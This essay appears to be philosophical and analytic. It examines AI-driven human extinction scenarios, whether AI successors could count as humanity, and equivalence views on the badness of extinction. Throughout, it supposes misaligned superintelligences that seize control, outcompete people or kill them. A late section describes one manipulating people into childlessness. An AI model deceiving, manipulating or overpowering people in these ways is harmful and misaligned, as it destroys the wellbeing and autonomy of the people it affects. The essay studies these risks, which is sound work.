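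Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy and the state, though they may be richer than today. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy no longer maintains the supply chains that keep them alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which machines displace human labour and people can no longer afford to survive, and classifies the risk as unintentional.

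Neither condition is extinction. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme version to "cattle in an industrial farm", which resembles case 7 with a captive population of perhaps billions. They claim only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". They also quote a more definite forecast from Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control and then die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s.

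Such an extinction would be terminal but not final, because the automated economy would remain. The definition of a successor requires only a system that could take humanity's place, so the economy would qualify even though it is not a being. If nothing in it were conscious, the result would be the same as in case 2. However slowly it happened, the extinction would not be phyletic, because the machines that outbid people for farmland would not be descended from the people who starved.

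Whether an extinction is "terminal" or "final" does not depend on how people die. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone within hours, while in a scenario that Imagining the Digital Future published, humans lose control without noticing and "gradually dwindle in number over the course of a generation". If machines remained afterwards, both extinctions would be terminal and non-final. Anyone who thinks the difference matters has to describe the process of Going Extinct separately.

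*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. This assumption affects the classification because, if the machines still needed human technicians when the population collapsed, they would break down too, and gradual disempowerment would end in final extinction.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

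If a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid killed everyone, the extinction would ordinarily be final, because none of these could take humanity's place. A superintelligence that killed everyone could also become humanity's successor.

The causes overlap, however. Consensus-1 kills people with engineered diseases, and Critch expects that armed conflict might kill off humanity after it had ceded control to machines. "Superintelligence" describes who or what brings about the deaths, and a pandemic or nuclear war could be the means, so a list of extinction risks that includes all three can count the same event twice.

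Whether an extinction is final also depends on what else exists when it happens. If terrorists had killed everyone in 2025 with the pathogens from *AI 2027*, humanity would have had no successors, because that year's AI systems could not have kept their own power stations running. If the terrorists used the same pathogens in the story's 2030, the robots would keep working, so the extinction would be terminal without being final, even though no AI had harmed anyone. The same would be true if an asteroid killed everyone on Earth after people had built a self-sufficient colony of machines on the Moon.

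## Whether AI successors would be posthumans

Under Torres's late 2025 wording, an extinction is final unless posthumans replace us. Anyone who adopts this wording has to decide whether a superintelligence that outlived us would be a posthuman, which roughly means a being beyond the human range that continues humanity. Philosophers have offered several criteria, some for "posthuman" and others for "human" or "humanity", and they do not all cover the same machines.

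Suppose one of four kinds of machine runs the Earth after the last human dies. An *uploaded mind* is a program that emulates one person's brain processes. Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, expects a successful upload to keep the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. A *language-trained AI* learned from human books, letters and websites, as today's chatbots do, before it became superintelligent. A *single-minded optimiser* has one goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and treats everything else as a means to it. A *machine-designed AI* is designed by other AI systems, perhaps over many generations, without human engineers or human texts. The types can overlap, since a company could train a system on human writing and end up with one that pursues only paperclips.

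### Capacity

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as "a being that has at least one posthuman capacity". A posthuman capacity is a general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human being could attain without new technology. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the ability to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as the ability to understand subjects such as music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

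A being needs only one of these capacities to count as posthuman. A woman who still ran a business at 170 would qualify even if she were no cleverer or happier than her neighbours. A superintelligence would qualify through cognition alone, whether or not it could enjoy anything, so three of the four machines qualify. An uploaded mind might think no better than the person did, but it could still qualify because, without an ageing body, it could stay active for centuries.

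Read literally, this definition makes bowhead whales posthuman if their lives count as active and productive, because they can live for more than two hundred years. Few people would accept that, since the word suggests something that came out of humanity. Bostrom seems to assume this. In his paper, he asks whether it could be good for people to *become* posthuman, and his main example is an ordinary person whose bad knee heals, whose memory sharpens and who eventually invents new forms of art.

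The abstract of a reprint, Bostrom (2013), *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, makes the assumption explicit by defining a posthuman as "a human being" with at least one posthuman capacity. The added word "human" excludes the whale and every machine that was never a human being. A superintelligence that killed everyone would clearly be a posthuman under the 2008 wording but not under the 2013 wording. The abstract may just be a loose paraphrase, so it is weak evidence that Bostrom changed his mind.

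Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, but he says that others could be wretched, and he treats moral status as a separate question. He does not mean "posthuman" as praise, so someone could agree that the paperclip maker is a posthuman and find no consolation in that. He also has some sympathy with the view that the word causes more confusion than clarity.

### Origin

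Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", a definition based on a being's origin rather than its capacities. His reason, quoted by Finneron-Burns, is that the biological concept of a species need not match "what we have reason to value". He thinks it might be very desirable for our descendants to change so much that they could no longer interbreed with present-day people, depending on what they became.

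That is a good argument against caring about species membership as such, but coming from a particular planet is also a poor guide to what we value. If "humanity" means intelligent life that comes from Earth, then humanity survives even if the optimiser kills everyone and makes paperclips for a billion years. Humanity would be extinct, by the same definition, if friendly aliens found the Earth empty, learned our languages, played our music and finished our scientific projects.

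The definition also depends on how much intelligence is required. Chimpanzees are intelligent by many measures, and if they qualify, a pandemic that killed every person but spared chimpanzees would not end humanity. Finneron-Burns avoids this by reading the phrase as referring, for now, to human beings collectively. The word "life" is also unclear. Torres counts a superintelligence as humanity on this definition only "insofar as" it is an intelligent life form, and it would be strange if humanity's survival depended on whether a computer program has a metabolism. Read loosely, the definition covers all four machines.

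Bostrom can still condemn the paperclip future without calling it an extinction. He can call it an existential catastrophe because it would ruin the potential of intelligent life. Finneron-Burns notes that he takes the same view of a future in which a small human population "ekes out a miserable existence".

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, adds the condition that successors be moral agents. According to Finneron-Burns, he uses "humanity" for human beings because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and he would include any "new kinds of moral agents" to which we give rise. The paperclip maker would presumably fail this test. A language-trained AI is harder to classify, because it might predict perfectly what a conscientious person would say about any dilemma and yet never act on the answer. A human psychopath who did the same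 would still belong to humanity by birth, whereas the AI could belong only by being a moral agent.

### Descent and moral status

Greaves and MacAskill, as Torres quotes them, use "human" to mean both *Homo sapiens* and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have".

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that mistreating it wrongs the being itself. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, whereas smashing the neighbour's guitar wrongs only the neighbour. If a machine had moral status comparable to ours, destroying it without good reason would be about as serious as killing a person. Moral status differs from how well a life goes. In Bostrom's example, a person who dies of a painful illness at fifteen, after years of poverty, has a worse life than someone who lives happily to eighty, but the two can have equal moral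 status.

The definition requires descent as well as moral status. The friendly aliens would have moral status without being our descendants. But the quoted wording does not define "descendant". Birth cannot be necessary, because the definition allows non-biological descendants. A machine might instead count as a descendant because humans built it or because it learned from them.

Building something does not by itself make it a descendant, since people also build dams and dishwashers. Some people nevertheless speak of AI as humanity's offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's "artificial progeny", and Torres calls a superintelligence's killing of its makers "a technological case of parricide". Elsewhere, in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes autonomous AIs as "entirely separate from us". Having moral status would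 not make something we built a descendant either. If chemists accidentally produced a conscious slime with nothing human about it, they might owe it a good deal, but it would be strange to call it their descendant.

The slime received no traits from the chemists, whereas a child gets traits from its parents and would have turned out differently if they had been different people. An AI trained on human texts similarly gets its vocabulary, its jokes and some of its prejudices from the people who wrote them. But learning alone is not enough for descent either. A student who learns Latin from Cicero's letters becomes his descendant only in a figurative sense. And if aliens found our libraries after we had died out and trained a machine on them, few people would conclude that humanity had come back.

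Humans can also build an AI that inherits little from them. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with the rules and no human games, so its builders passed on very little of how humans play.

A system that humans both build and teach has a better claim to being posthuman. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that even a superintelligence that wiped us out might be a "super-successor", since humans would have "created and educated" it. They think it would certainly incorporate much of what humans have been and done. "Certainly" is too strong, unless knowing about people counts as incorporating what they have been and done. A superintelligence might know everything about human kindness without being kind, and use that knowledge only to predict what kind people will do.

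Lavazza and Vilaça compare the super-successor to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and went on to have both good and bad descendants. The comparison shows that a murderer can remain part of a family, but Cain was already Adam's son when he killed Abel, whereas the machine's membership of the human family is the point in dispute. Adoption would be a closer parallel, since adopted children belong to a family without a genetic link. But adoptive parents take a child in as their own, and it is not obvious that a company does this when it trains a chatbot on websites in order to sell it.

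Whether an AI designed by another machine is our descendant depends on which relation counts. If building is enough, every later AI in the chain is our descendant, because humans built the first machine. If the AI must also inherit human traits, the link can weaken over generations. For example, if each generation kept nine-tenths of the human traits of the one before, only about an eighth would remain after twenty generations. Biological descent does not weaken in this way, so we are still descended from fish even though we hardly resemble them.

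Uploaded minds have the best claim to be descendants, because each takes its whole psychology from a human being. Torres denies that an upload would be the person it came from, because the program could be copied and the copies could be in France and China at the same time, but nobody can be in two places at once. This argument counts against the hope of surviving as an upload, but an upload could still be a descendant, just as a daughter is descended from her mother without being the same person.

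### Evidence on machine consciousness

Whether a machine has moral status comparable to ours probably depends on whether it is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences. At the end of 2026, no test for consciousness is generally accepted, and philosophers and AI companies disagree about whether any existing system might be conscious.

The disagreement is partly theoretical. Computationalists explain each mental ability by breaking it down into parts that follow algorithms, so they hold that thought does not depend on what the thinker is made of. On this view, a machine that reproduced the computational organisation of a conscious being would also be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça, drawing on the philosopher Susan Schneider, think the assumptions behind this view are far from obvious. They also think engineers are a long way from building such a duplicate of a human being. Torres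 doubts that uploading would create a conscious mind. Even if computationalism is true, it supports the case for consciousness more strongly for the upload than for the other three machines, because they need not share the organisation of a human brain.

Schneider and her colleague Turner proposed a behavioural test for machine consciousness in 2017. An examiner asks the machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical parts, and how it understands reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and body swapping. The examiner also checks whether it prefers certain events to be in the future rather than the past. A machine that doesn't use language could still provide evidence of consciousness by commemorating the dead.

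Lavazza and Vilaça object that advanced language models could easily pass the test unless developers restricted their training. Human writing contains many descriptions of ghosts, funerals and people waking up in someone else's body, so a system can learn how conscious beings talk about such things without being conscious. Its denials are hardly better evidence, since developers can train a model to deny that it is conscious. The test would be more informative for a machine-designed AI that had never processed human texts, because if it began to wonder whether it could outlast its hardware, it could not have copied the thought from us.

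Greaves and MacAskill's definition of posthumans requires both descent from humans and moral status. This is awkward to apply to AI, because learning from more human writing strengthens the case that a machine descends from humans but makes its own words weaker evidence about whether it has experiences.

### Inherited human value

Lavazza and Vilaça mainly discuss a different kind of successor, one that people would build on purpose. They imagine that climate change or an incurable virus has made human extinction unavoidable but slow enough to leave time to prepare. They argue that people should then create non-organic "heirs" to preserve some of what is valuable about humanity. The heirs should at least be "sentient (conscious) or rational".

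Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot, Klara, to take the place of her gravely ill daughter Josie. Each humanoid robot would likewise study one person and reproduce that person's voice, posture, knowledge and affections. Developers would give the robot a large store of memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, rather than scan anyone's brain. Robots that did not copy a particular individual would get experiences typical of human beings, perhaps of outstanding ones. A machine-learning algorithm would help choose the traits all the robots should share, such as rationality and an aversion to harming others. Billions of robots would be too many to build, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and whether to leave out criminals.

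The robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that unconscious robots would preserve only part of humanity's value, but argue that such robots could still be a new kind of moral agent. In the novel, Klara gives up a component she needs, hoping that the Sun will cure Josie in return. An unconscious robot could do the same, though it would not feel the loss.

The minimum condition that an heir be "sentient (conscious) or rational" is too broad, because the "or" admits an AI that is rational but not sentient. Lavazza and Vilaça describe Klara's choice of means to fixed ends as rational, and a single-minded optimiser does this very well. The paperclip maker therefore meets the minimum condition. It fails only the further requirement that an heir carry on the best human qualities, so the account relies almost entirely on that requirement to exclude unsuitable heirs.

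Erler (2024) objects in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that people might do better to put the effort into preventing extinction. Erler also argues that the plan offers little protection against a superintelligence, which might take the successors' computers for its own use. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors could fight it off. Erler answers that any network able to do so would be a safe and very powerful AI, which should be able to save humans as well. This seems right, at least if the network is ready before the attack.

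Erler also doubts that the superintelligence would make a worthy successor. In the usual scenarios it is an unconscious tool that carries out its instructions perversely, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner. There is little reason to expect such a tool to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor. But those scenarios assume that it would be unconscious, which no one has established. Developers who aim only at usefulness might produce consciousness by accident.

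His main objection concerns the unconscious robots. He grants that people might survive as unconscious machines if survival requires only a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires, and if a machine can have these without experiencing anything. But he expects that few of us would choose extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. If the robots are not the same people as we are, it is no easier to see what would be good about their existence.

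Erler concludes that the argument works much better for conscious successors. If they were also the same individuals as the people they came from, humanity would disappear while its members lived on as a posthuman species, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction. Of the four machines, only the uploaded mind could make this happen, and only if Torres is wrong about copying.

In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) deny that they accept extinction too readily. They see the robots as insurance, which people can take out while still trying to prevent a fire. They add that an AI built to save us from extinction would raise the same safety problems as their robots. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about prevention.

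In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça concede that a "zombie" AI, which carries out orders without any experience, would not preserve the value that human beings have. The successors they propose would instead have a value "oriented towards" preserving human heritage and creating new life that could one day become conscious. They also suggest hybrid successors that combine digital devices with brain organoids, which are small pieces of laboratory-grown brain tissue.

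The robots' work would then be worth doing because conscious life might return later. This defence is coherent, but if conscious life never returned, Erler's objection would apply in full. The insurance policy also assumes that human beings choose their heirs in advance. If a superintelligence killed everyone within a week, they would have no time to choose, and it would be a matter of luck whether the superintelligence had inherited anything worth keeping.

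### Human bodies

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". None of the four machines meets this definition, because even one that reasons, makes art and flourishes lacks a human body.

She accepts that anyone who includes bodies in the definition must explain why they matter. Her answer uses Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. From a cosmic point of view, it makes no difference whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it may still matter *to us* that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

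That is a good reason for human beings to want human beings to continue, but it is a weaker basis for a definition, because people can feel kinship with beings that lack human bodies. A widow might feel closer to an upload of her husband than to a stranger on another continent. It is also not always clear what has a human body. A hybrid with human brain tissue has human cells but no human body, while a computer program that controlled a body grown from human cells might have one.

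Requiring humanity to flourish in order to count as surviving causes a different problem. In Finneron-Burns's Hell on Earth case, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She concludes that humanity has ended, even though billions of people may be alive. Suppose that the government falls after sixty years and the next generation flourishes. Either humanity has returned from extinction or it never went extinct, and in the second case nobody could have known during those sixty years whether humanity still existed.

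### The four machines compared

The table applies each criterion to the four machines. It assumes that all of them are intelligent enough to run the planet.

| Criterion | Uploaded mind | Language-trained AI | Single-minded optimiser | Machine-designed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, for any being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity, for human beings only | Only if an upload is still a human being | No | No | No |
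| Intelligent life from Earth | Yes, if software can be life | Yes, if software can be life | Yes, if software can be life | Yes, if software can be life |
| Descent plus comparable moral status | Yes, if it is conscious | Only if it is conscious, and building and teaching amount to descent | Probably not | Only if it is conscious and building alone is enough |
| Inherited human value | Yes, if the copy is faithful | Partly, if it adopts human values and does not merely know them | No | Only if earlier machines passed such values on |
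| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | No | No | No | No |

The optimiser passes only the tests of capacity and origin, and neither concerns whether its existence is good for anyone. The upload does best, but it is the machine least like the superintelligence in the usual extinction scenarios, in which a company builds a new system and loses control of it. That system would most likely be a language-trained AI or something that such an AI had designed, and either would pass the important tests only partly or under certain conditions.

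### The Narrow and Broad definitions of humanity

Torres sorts these usages into two groups. On the Narrow definition, "humanity" means only the species *Homo sapiens*, while the Broad definition also includes successors that meet some condition, such as descent or moral status. Torres's minimal definition of extinction works with either.

Suppose humans build a conscious superintelligence with moral status comparable to ours and train it on their own writing, and it then kills all eight billion people. On the Narrow definition, humanity is extinct because no members remain. On Greaves and MacAskill's version of the Broad definition, humanity is not extinct if building and teaching the superintelligence count as descent, because the superintelligence is then a surviving member of humanity.

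If the machine is unconscious and has no moral status, it was never a member of humanity in Greaves and MacAskill's sense, so the killing is human extinction. On Bostrom's definition the machine still counts, so humanity has one surviving member and is not extinct. People who reject the Narrow definition can therefore disagree about whether the same killing ended humanity.

One reason to doubt that humanity could survive as a superintelligence is that it would be a single machine. Finneron-Burns doubts that even a surviving man and woman would be enough, but a superintelligence might run millions of copies of itself or preserve a whole civilization's knowledge, which two people could not do. A better reason for doubt is that it killed everyone else, although none of the Broad versions disqualifies a successor for that.

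Finneron-Burns's own definition fits neither group. She agrees with the Narrow definition that no machine can be part of humanity, but she thinks humanity can end while *Homo sapiens* survives.

Torres thinks most people have the Narrow definition in mind, and calls the broader usage a "trick" because it lets people say they oppose human extinction even if they don't mind our species disappearing. Torres cites no survey, but is surely right about ordinary speech. The charge of trickery is unfair to Greaves and MacAskill, who state their definition openly. The charge is stronger against public warnings that leave the word undefined. In May 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Torres argues that some prominent signatories were not mainly worried about the survival of *Homo sapiens*, but accepts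 that not everyone who signed shares that outlook.

In Truthdig, Torres makes a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that humanity should not "be replaced by something bleak". Torres says they count posthuman descendants as part of humanity without telling their readers. The word "bleak" does allow for a replacement they would welcome. But they are warning about a machine that kills everyone and leaves nothing worthwhile behind, which someone who uses the Narrow definition can oppose just as firmly.

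### When an unconscious successor means normative extinction

Torres describes two worlds that look exactly alike. In both, people run experiments, write poems, cheer for their teams and sit in bars, but in the second, nobody has any experiences. Torres, who criticises the transhumanist and longtermist movements, reports that most of their adherents would consider the second world worthless. For them, replacing humanity with unconscious machines would be no better than leaving no successors at all.

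Such a replacement is normative extinction only if the machines are unconscious, which is a factual claim, and a successor ought to be conscious, which is a value judgment. Erler's sleepwalker example supports the value judgment. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that judgment only in part, because they think unconscious robots could still carry some of humanity's value.

Torres also classifies replacement by a paperclip maker as normative extinction, this time because the machine would do nothing except make paperclips. Making the machine conscious might not change this, even if every new paperclip gave it intense joy. Two people could agree on every fact about the machine, including how it feels, and still disagree about whether the outcome was normative extinction. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters might find nothing missing, while someone who thinks a successor should also be capable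 of friendship, curiosity or a sense of right and wrong would still call it normative extinction.

Normative extinction can also happen without human extinction in the Broad sense. If the joyful paperclip maker counted as a descendant with moral status comparable to ours, humanity would survive on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, even though its only remaining member wanted only paperclips.

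## Equivalence views: only the manner of dying out matters

An equivalence theorist doesn't need to decide whether a joyful paperclip maker is a posthuman, a descendant or a member of humanity, because on this view only Going Extinct can be bad. Torres, who holds such a view "with some qualifications", says that "extinction" then only marks the upper limit of a catastrophe, the point at which it has killed everyone.

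### The no-victim argument

The usual argument for equivalence views has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If no one exists, humanity's absence harms no one.
2. What harms no one is not bad.
3. So Being Extinct is not bad.

Critics of the first premise think humanity's absence deprives the people who could have lived. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but infertile. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) gives a version in which existing people have a wellbeing of 10 if they all take the pill. If many refuse, existing people have 8, but a great many later people have 10. Jeff McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse, although it is better for everyone who exists. He concludes that the people who never get to live must matter for their own sakes.

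Roberts agrees that people who never exist matter, and even that they lose something by never existing, but she denies that this loss counts. On her "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. A child hit by a car meets this condition, but a child whom nobody conceives does not. Roberts supports the thesis with the intuition that people need not have children but must do well by the children they have. Her reply keeps the conclusion but changes the premise to the claim that humanity's absence harms no one *in a way that counts*. McMahan cannot simply assume that the distinction is false, but someone who lacks the intuition has little reason to accept the distinction.

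The second premise faces Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can conceive this month and have a child with a painful but bearable illness, or wait three months and have a different, healthy child. If she doesn't wait, she harms no one, because the sick child would otherwise never have lived. Yet most people think it would be better to wait.

The premise is therefore too strong. An equivalence theorist can weaken it to say that an outcome is bad only if someone in it is worse off than they, or another person in their place, could have been. The sick child's case meets this condition and an empty world does not, so the conclusion still follows. But if it matters that a happier person lives instead of a less happy one, even though neither could complain, it is hard to explain why it doesn't matter that a happy person lives instead of nobody.

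### Narveson's utilitarianism

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Narveson responds to the complaint that utilitarians must produce as many happy children as possible. He reads the classical principle as saying that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. He later summarized this as a commitment to "making people happy" and not to "making happy people".

Narveson's main example is a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. It will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. The average does rise, but nobody who heard the announcement becomes any happier. Narveson thinks a couple would commit the same fallacy if they argued that having a happy child would increase the general happiness. The child cannot be happier than before, because the child did not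 exist before.

Narveson argues that this reasoning does not permit having a miserable child, even though that child was not better off before either. On his view, the duty to relieve suffering applies to every person who suffers, and people can break it only if such a person exists. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child create a case in which they break this duty, but not having a happy child creates no such case. Similarly, people must keep their promises but need not make as many promises as possible. At the end of the paper, he says that a universe with people in it would not, "as such", be morally better than one without, and that preferring the universe with people is not a moral preference.

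The weak point is the step from what we have a duty to do to which outcome is better. An empty universe may still be worse even if nobody breaks a duty by leaving it empty. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, rejects any view that requires us to create people just because they would be happy, yet accepts that there is "moral pressure to avoid extinction".

John Broome found a more technical problem with the claim that adding people is neutral. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 5, or the same child with a wellbeing of 10. If adding the child leaves the world exactly as good in both cases, the two outcomes with the child must be equally good. But the outcome with a wellbeing of 10 is plainly better. Roberts therefore restricts the claim, so that adding people is neutral only if no available outcome would be better for them. This removes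 the contradiction, but it implies that a future full of people who are happy, but could have been happier, may be worse than no future at all.

### The contractualist version

Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion in her 2017 article, which follows T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) explains that, for Scanlon, a reasonable objection to a principle must be some individual's own and cannot appeal to impersonal values, such as the value of there being music. Finneron-Burns argues that possible people have no such objection. If a principle allows us not to create someone and we don't, that person never exists to be burdened by it. She infers that an extinction with no "involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests" would not be wrong.

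Beard and Kaczmarek object that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. They adopt Parfit's idea that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. Preventing a good life would then fail to benefit someone who would have been glad of it, which could be grounds for complaint.

Finneron-Burns warned that if non-existence harms possible people, even everyday activities become wrong, since almost anything we do prevents somebody's conception. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims need not be equal to those of existing people. If they are weaker, a woman's claim to decide whether to have a child can easily override them. Possible people's claims would then matter mainly where avoiding extinction burdened existing people very little, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it seems.

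On equivalence views, it hardly matters whether a superintelligence or something else kills everyone. Anyone alive today could reasonably reject a principle that let a company expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent.

### Violent and painless killing

If a superintelligence attacked people with drones and pathogens while wrecking farms and power grids, every equivalence theorist would call the resulting extinction terrible because of the suffering and early deaths.

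Suppose a superintelligent AI kills everyone in the same instant, without pain or warning. Nobody suffers, so an equivalence theorist's verdict depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus thought it does not, because "when death comes, then we do not exist" (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Dark Side*, 2016). His argument has the same structure as the no-victim argument, and an equivalence theorist who relies on one may seem committed to the other.

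The deprivation account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as a reply to Epicurus, lets equivalence theorists distinguish dying from never being conceived. It holds that death harms people by taking away good years they would otherwise have had. A woman who dies at thirty has had her life cut short, while a person who was never conceived had no life to shorten. Cushing, in *Don’t Fear the Reaper*, defends Epicurus by asking when the harm occurs, since the victim is not yet dead beforehand and no longer exists afterwards. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, replies that death may harm you "even though it harms you at no time". That seems right, because the comparison is between two whole lives, not two moments.

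An equivalence theorist who sides with Epicurus has to accept that instant extinction would not be bad at all. John Martin Fischer raised this worry with the example of a hermit whom someone could kill painlessly and in secret. After most murders, an Epicurean can point to the survivors' grief and fear, but nobody would be left to grieve for the hermit, or for eight billion people who died together. On this view, a superintelligence that spared one person would do something worse than one that spared nobody, because the survivor would suffer.

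*Epicurus, Death, and the Wrongness of Killing* suggests that Epicureans can treat the wrongness of killing as a "basic moral certainty" that needs no support from the badness of death. An equivalence theorist who accepted this would seriously weaken their own position, because if killing can be wrong without harming anyone, someone else can claim to be equally certain that ending humanity is wrong, whether or not it harms anyone.

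### Persuasion to stop having children

In Torres's variant of Metzinger's scenario, the superintelligence persuades people not to have children, using the philosopher David Benatar's argument that birth is always a net harm, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres expects equivalence theorists to have no objection, provided that the arguments are good and nobody is coerced. But the system is also skilled at manipulating people, which is different from giving them good arguments.

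A gap in ability does not by itself make agreement involuntary, since patients voluntarily agree to operations on the advice of surgeons who know far more than they do. But a patient can ask a second surgeon, whereas no human could check a superintelligence's reasoning, though another superintelligence might. A superintelligence could also tailor its argument to each listener, using one person's fear of climate change and another's memories of a bad childhood.

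One test is whether the system would have persuaded the same people of the opposite if that had suited its aims. If it would have talked them into having five children each, their childlessness reflects its aims and not their own judgement. The test concerns what the system would do, not what it could do, since a gifted teacher could also mislead her pupils. A misaligned superintelligence that says whatever serves its goals fails this test. One that argues only for what it believes might pass, though people would have to trust that it was honest.

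If the agreement was not voluntary, it is hard to explain what was bad about the result on Torres's version of the view, which counts only suffering and early death. A manipulated couple who live contentedly to ninety undergo neither. A broader version that counts every harm to existing people could include the couple's loss of the family they would have wanted. Contractualism handles the case most easily, because people can reject a principle that lets others manipulate them about something so important, even if they never discover the manipulation.

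Voluntary childlessness might still be hard on the last generation. Narveson allows that people might have a duty to have children if the existing population would suffer without them, and a society of ninety-year-olds with nobody to nurse them or grow their food seems to be such a case. Even Benatar suggests that creating some extra people might be justified to make the decline less miserable. A superintelligence could do the nursing and farming, but it probably could not relieve the loneliness.

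### Why the killing could still be among the worst possible events

A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people, the most any catastrophe could kill at that time. For an equivalence theorist, killing the last one percent of people adds about eighty million deaths, as many as killing any other one percent.

Torres argues that people are bad at grasping very large death tolls, and cites Günther Anders, a philosopher of the nuclear age. Anders used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. He called us "inverted utopians" because we build things whose effects we cannot imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine worlds they cannot build. Anders was a further-loss theorist, but an equivalence theorist can accept this idea, which fits the psychological finding that empathy weakens as the number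 of victims grows. To make large numbers easier to grasp, Torres suggests breaking them into smaller ones, for example by writing out a million deaths as "100,000 deaths" ten times. Eight billion deaths would require writing that phrase 80,000 times, and reading out the victims' names at one per second would take about 250 years.

This may weaken an objection to equivalence views, although it does not make the event worse. People who feel that eight billion deaths cannot account for the horror of extinction may feel this partly because they have not grasped the scale of eight billion deaths.

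Dying out may cause suffering that other catastrophes typically do not, which would add to its badness. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis. People in trouble often console one another by saying that it's not the end of the world, but people facing extinction could not. Lionel Verney, the narrator of Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), outlives everyone else in a pandemic and is crushingly lonely. Samuel Scheffler argues that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value.

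Nobody has observed a human extinction, so the thesis rests on novels and thought experiments. It also applies only if people know what is happening and have time to think about it, so it would add nothing to an instant extinction and little to one that was over within hours. It might add most to the 120 years of childlessness, in which nobody kills anyone.

The thesis is weaker than the claim that extinction-causing catastrophes are "different in kind, not just degree", which Torres lists among the field's key concepts. Torres explains that difference by the loss of all future value, which is the rival view. An equivalence theorist could accept the phrase only as a description of the despair.

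### How much risk existing people should accept

A view that counts only existing people can condemn the killing and still recommend running a high risk of it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts this perspective to see where it leads. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

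(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one third. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Equivalence theorists need not accept the 97% risk either. The calculation assumes that years of life are all people want for themselves, but someone might reasonably prefer forty fairly safe years to a 3% chance of fourteen centuries. A contractualist can add that a gain in average life expectancy does not entitle a company to gamble with the lives of people who refuse. But neither can object that the gamble also risks the existence of all later generations.

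### Conscious machines before and after the killing

If a superintelligence killed everyone, creating happy machines afterwards would neither offset the deaths nor count in its favour. Ten billion blissful minds might raise average happiness on Earth, but only in the way it rose in Fervia, and none of the victims would gain anything. Creating miserable minds would count against the superintelligence, however, for the same reason that it is wrong to have a miserable child.

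The interests of conscious AIs that already exist do count, however, if those AIs can suffer or lose a life worth having, because the no-victim argument does not depend on species. If people destroyed every data centre in a last attempt to save themselves, the deaths of conscious AIs would also count as harms.

More uncomfortably, benefits to existing AIs count too. If a conscious superintelligence would be far happier with the Earth to itself, a utilitarian who holds Narveson's early view would have to weigh its extra happiness against eight billion deaths, and a large enough gain would outweigh them. If the same machine came into existence the day after everyone died, its happiness would not count. Contractualists avoid this result because they compare individual objections, and no one's wish for more resources outweighs another person's objection to being killed.

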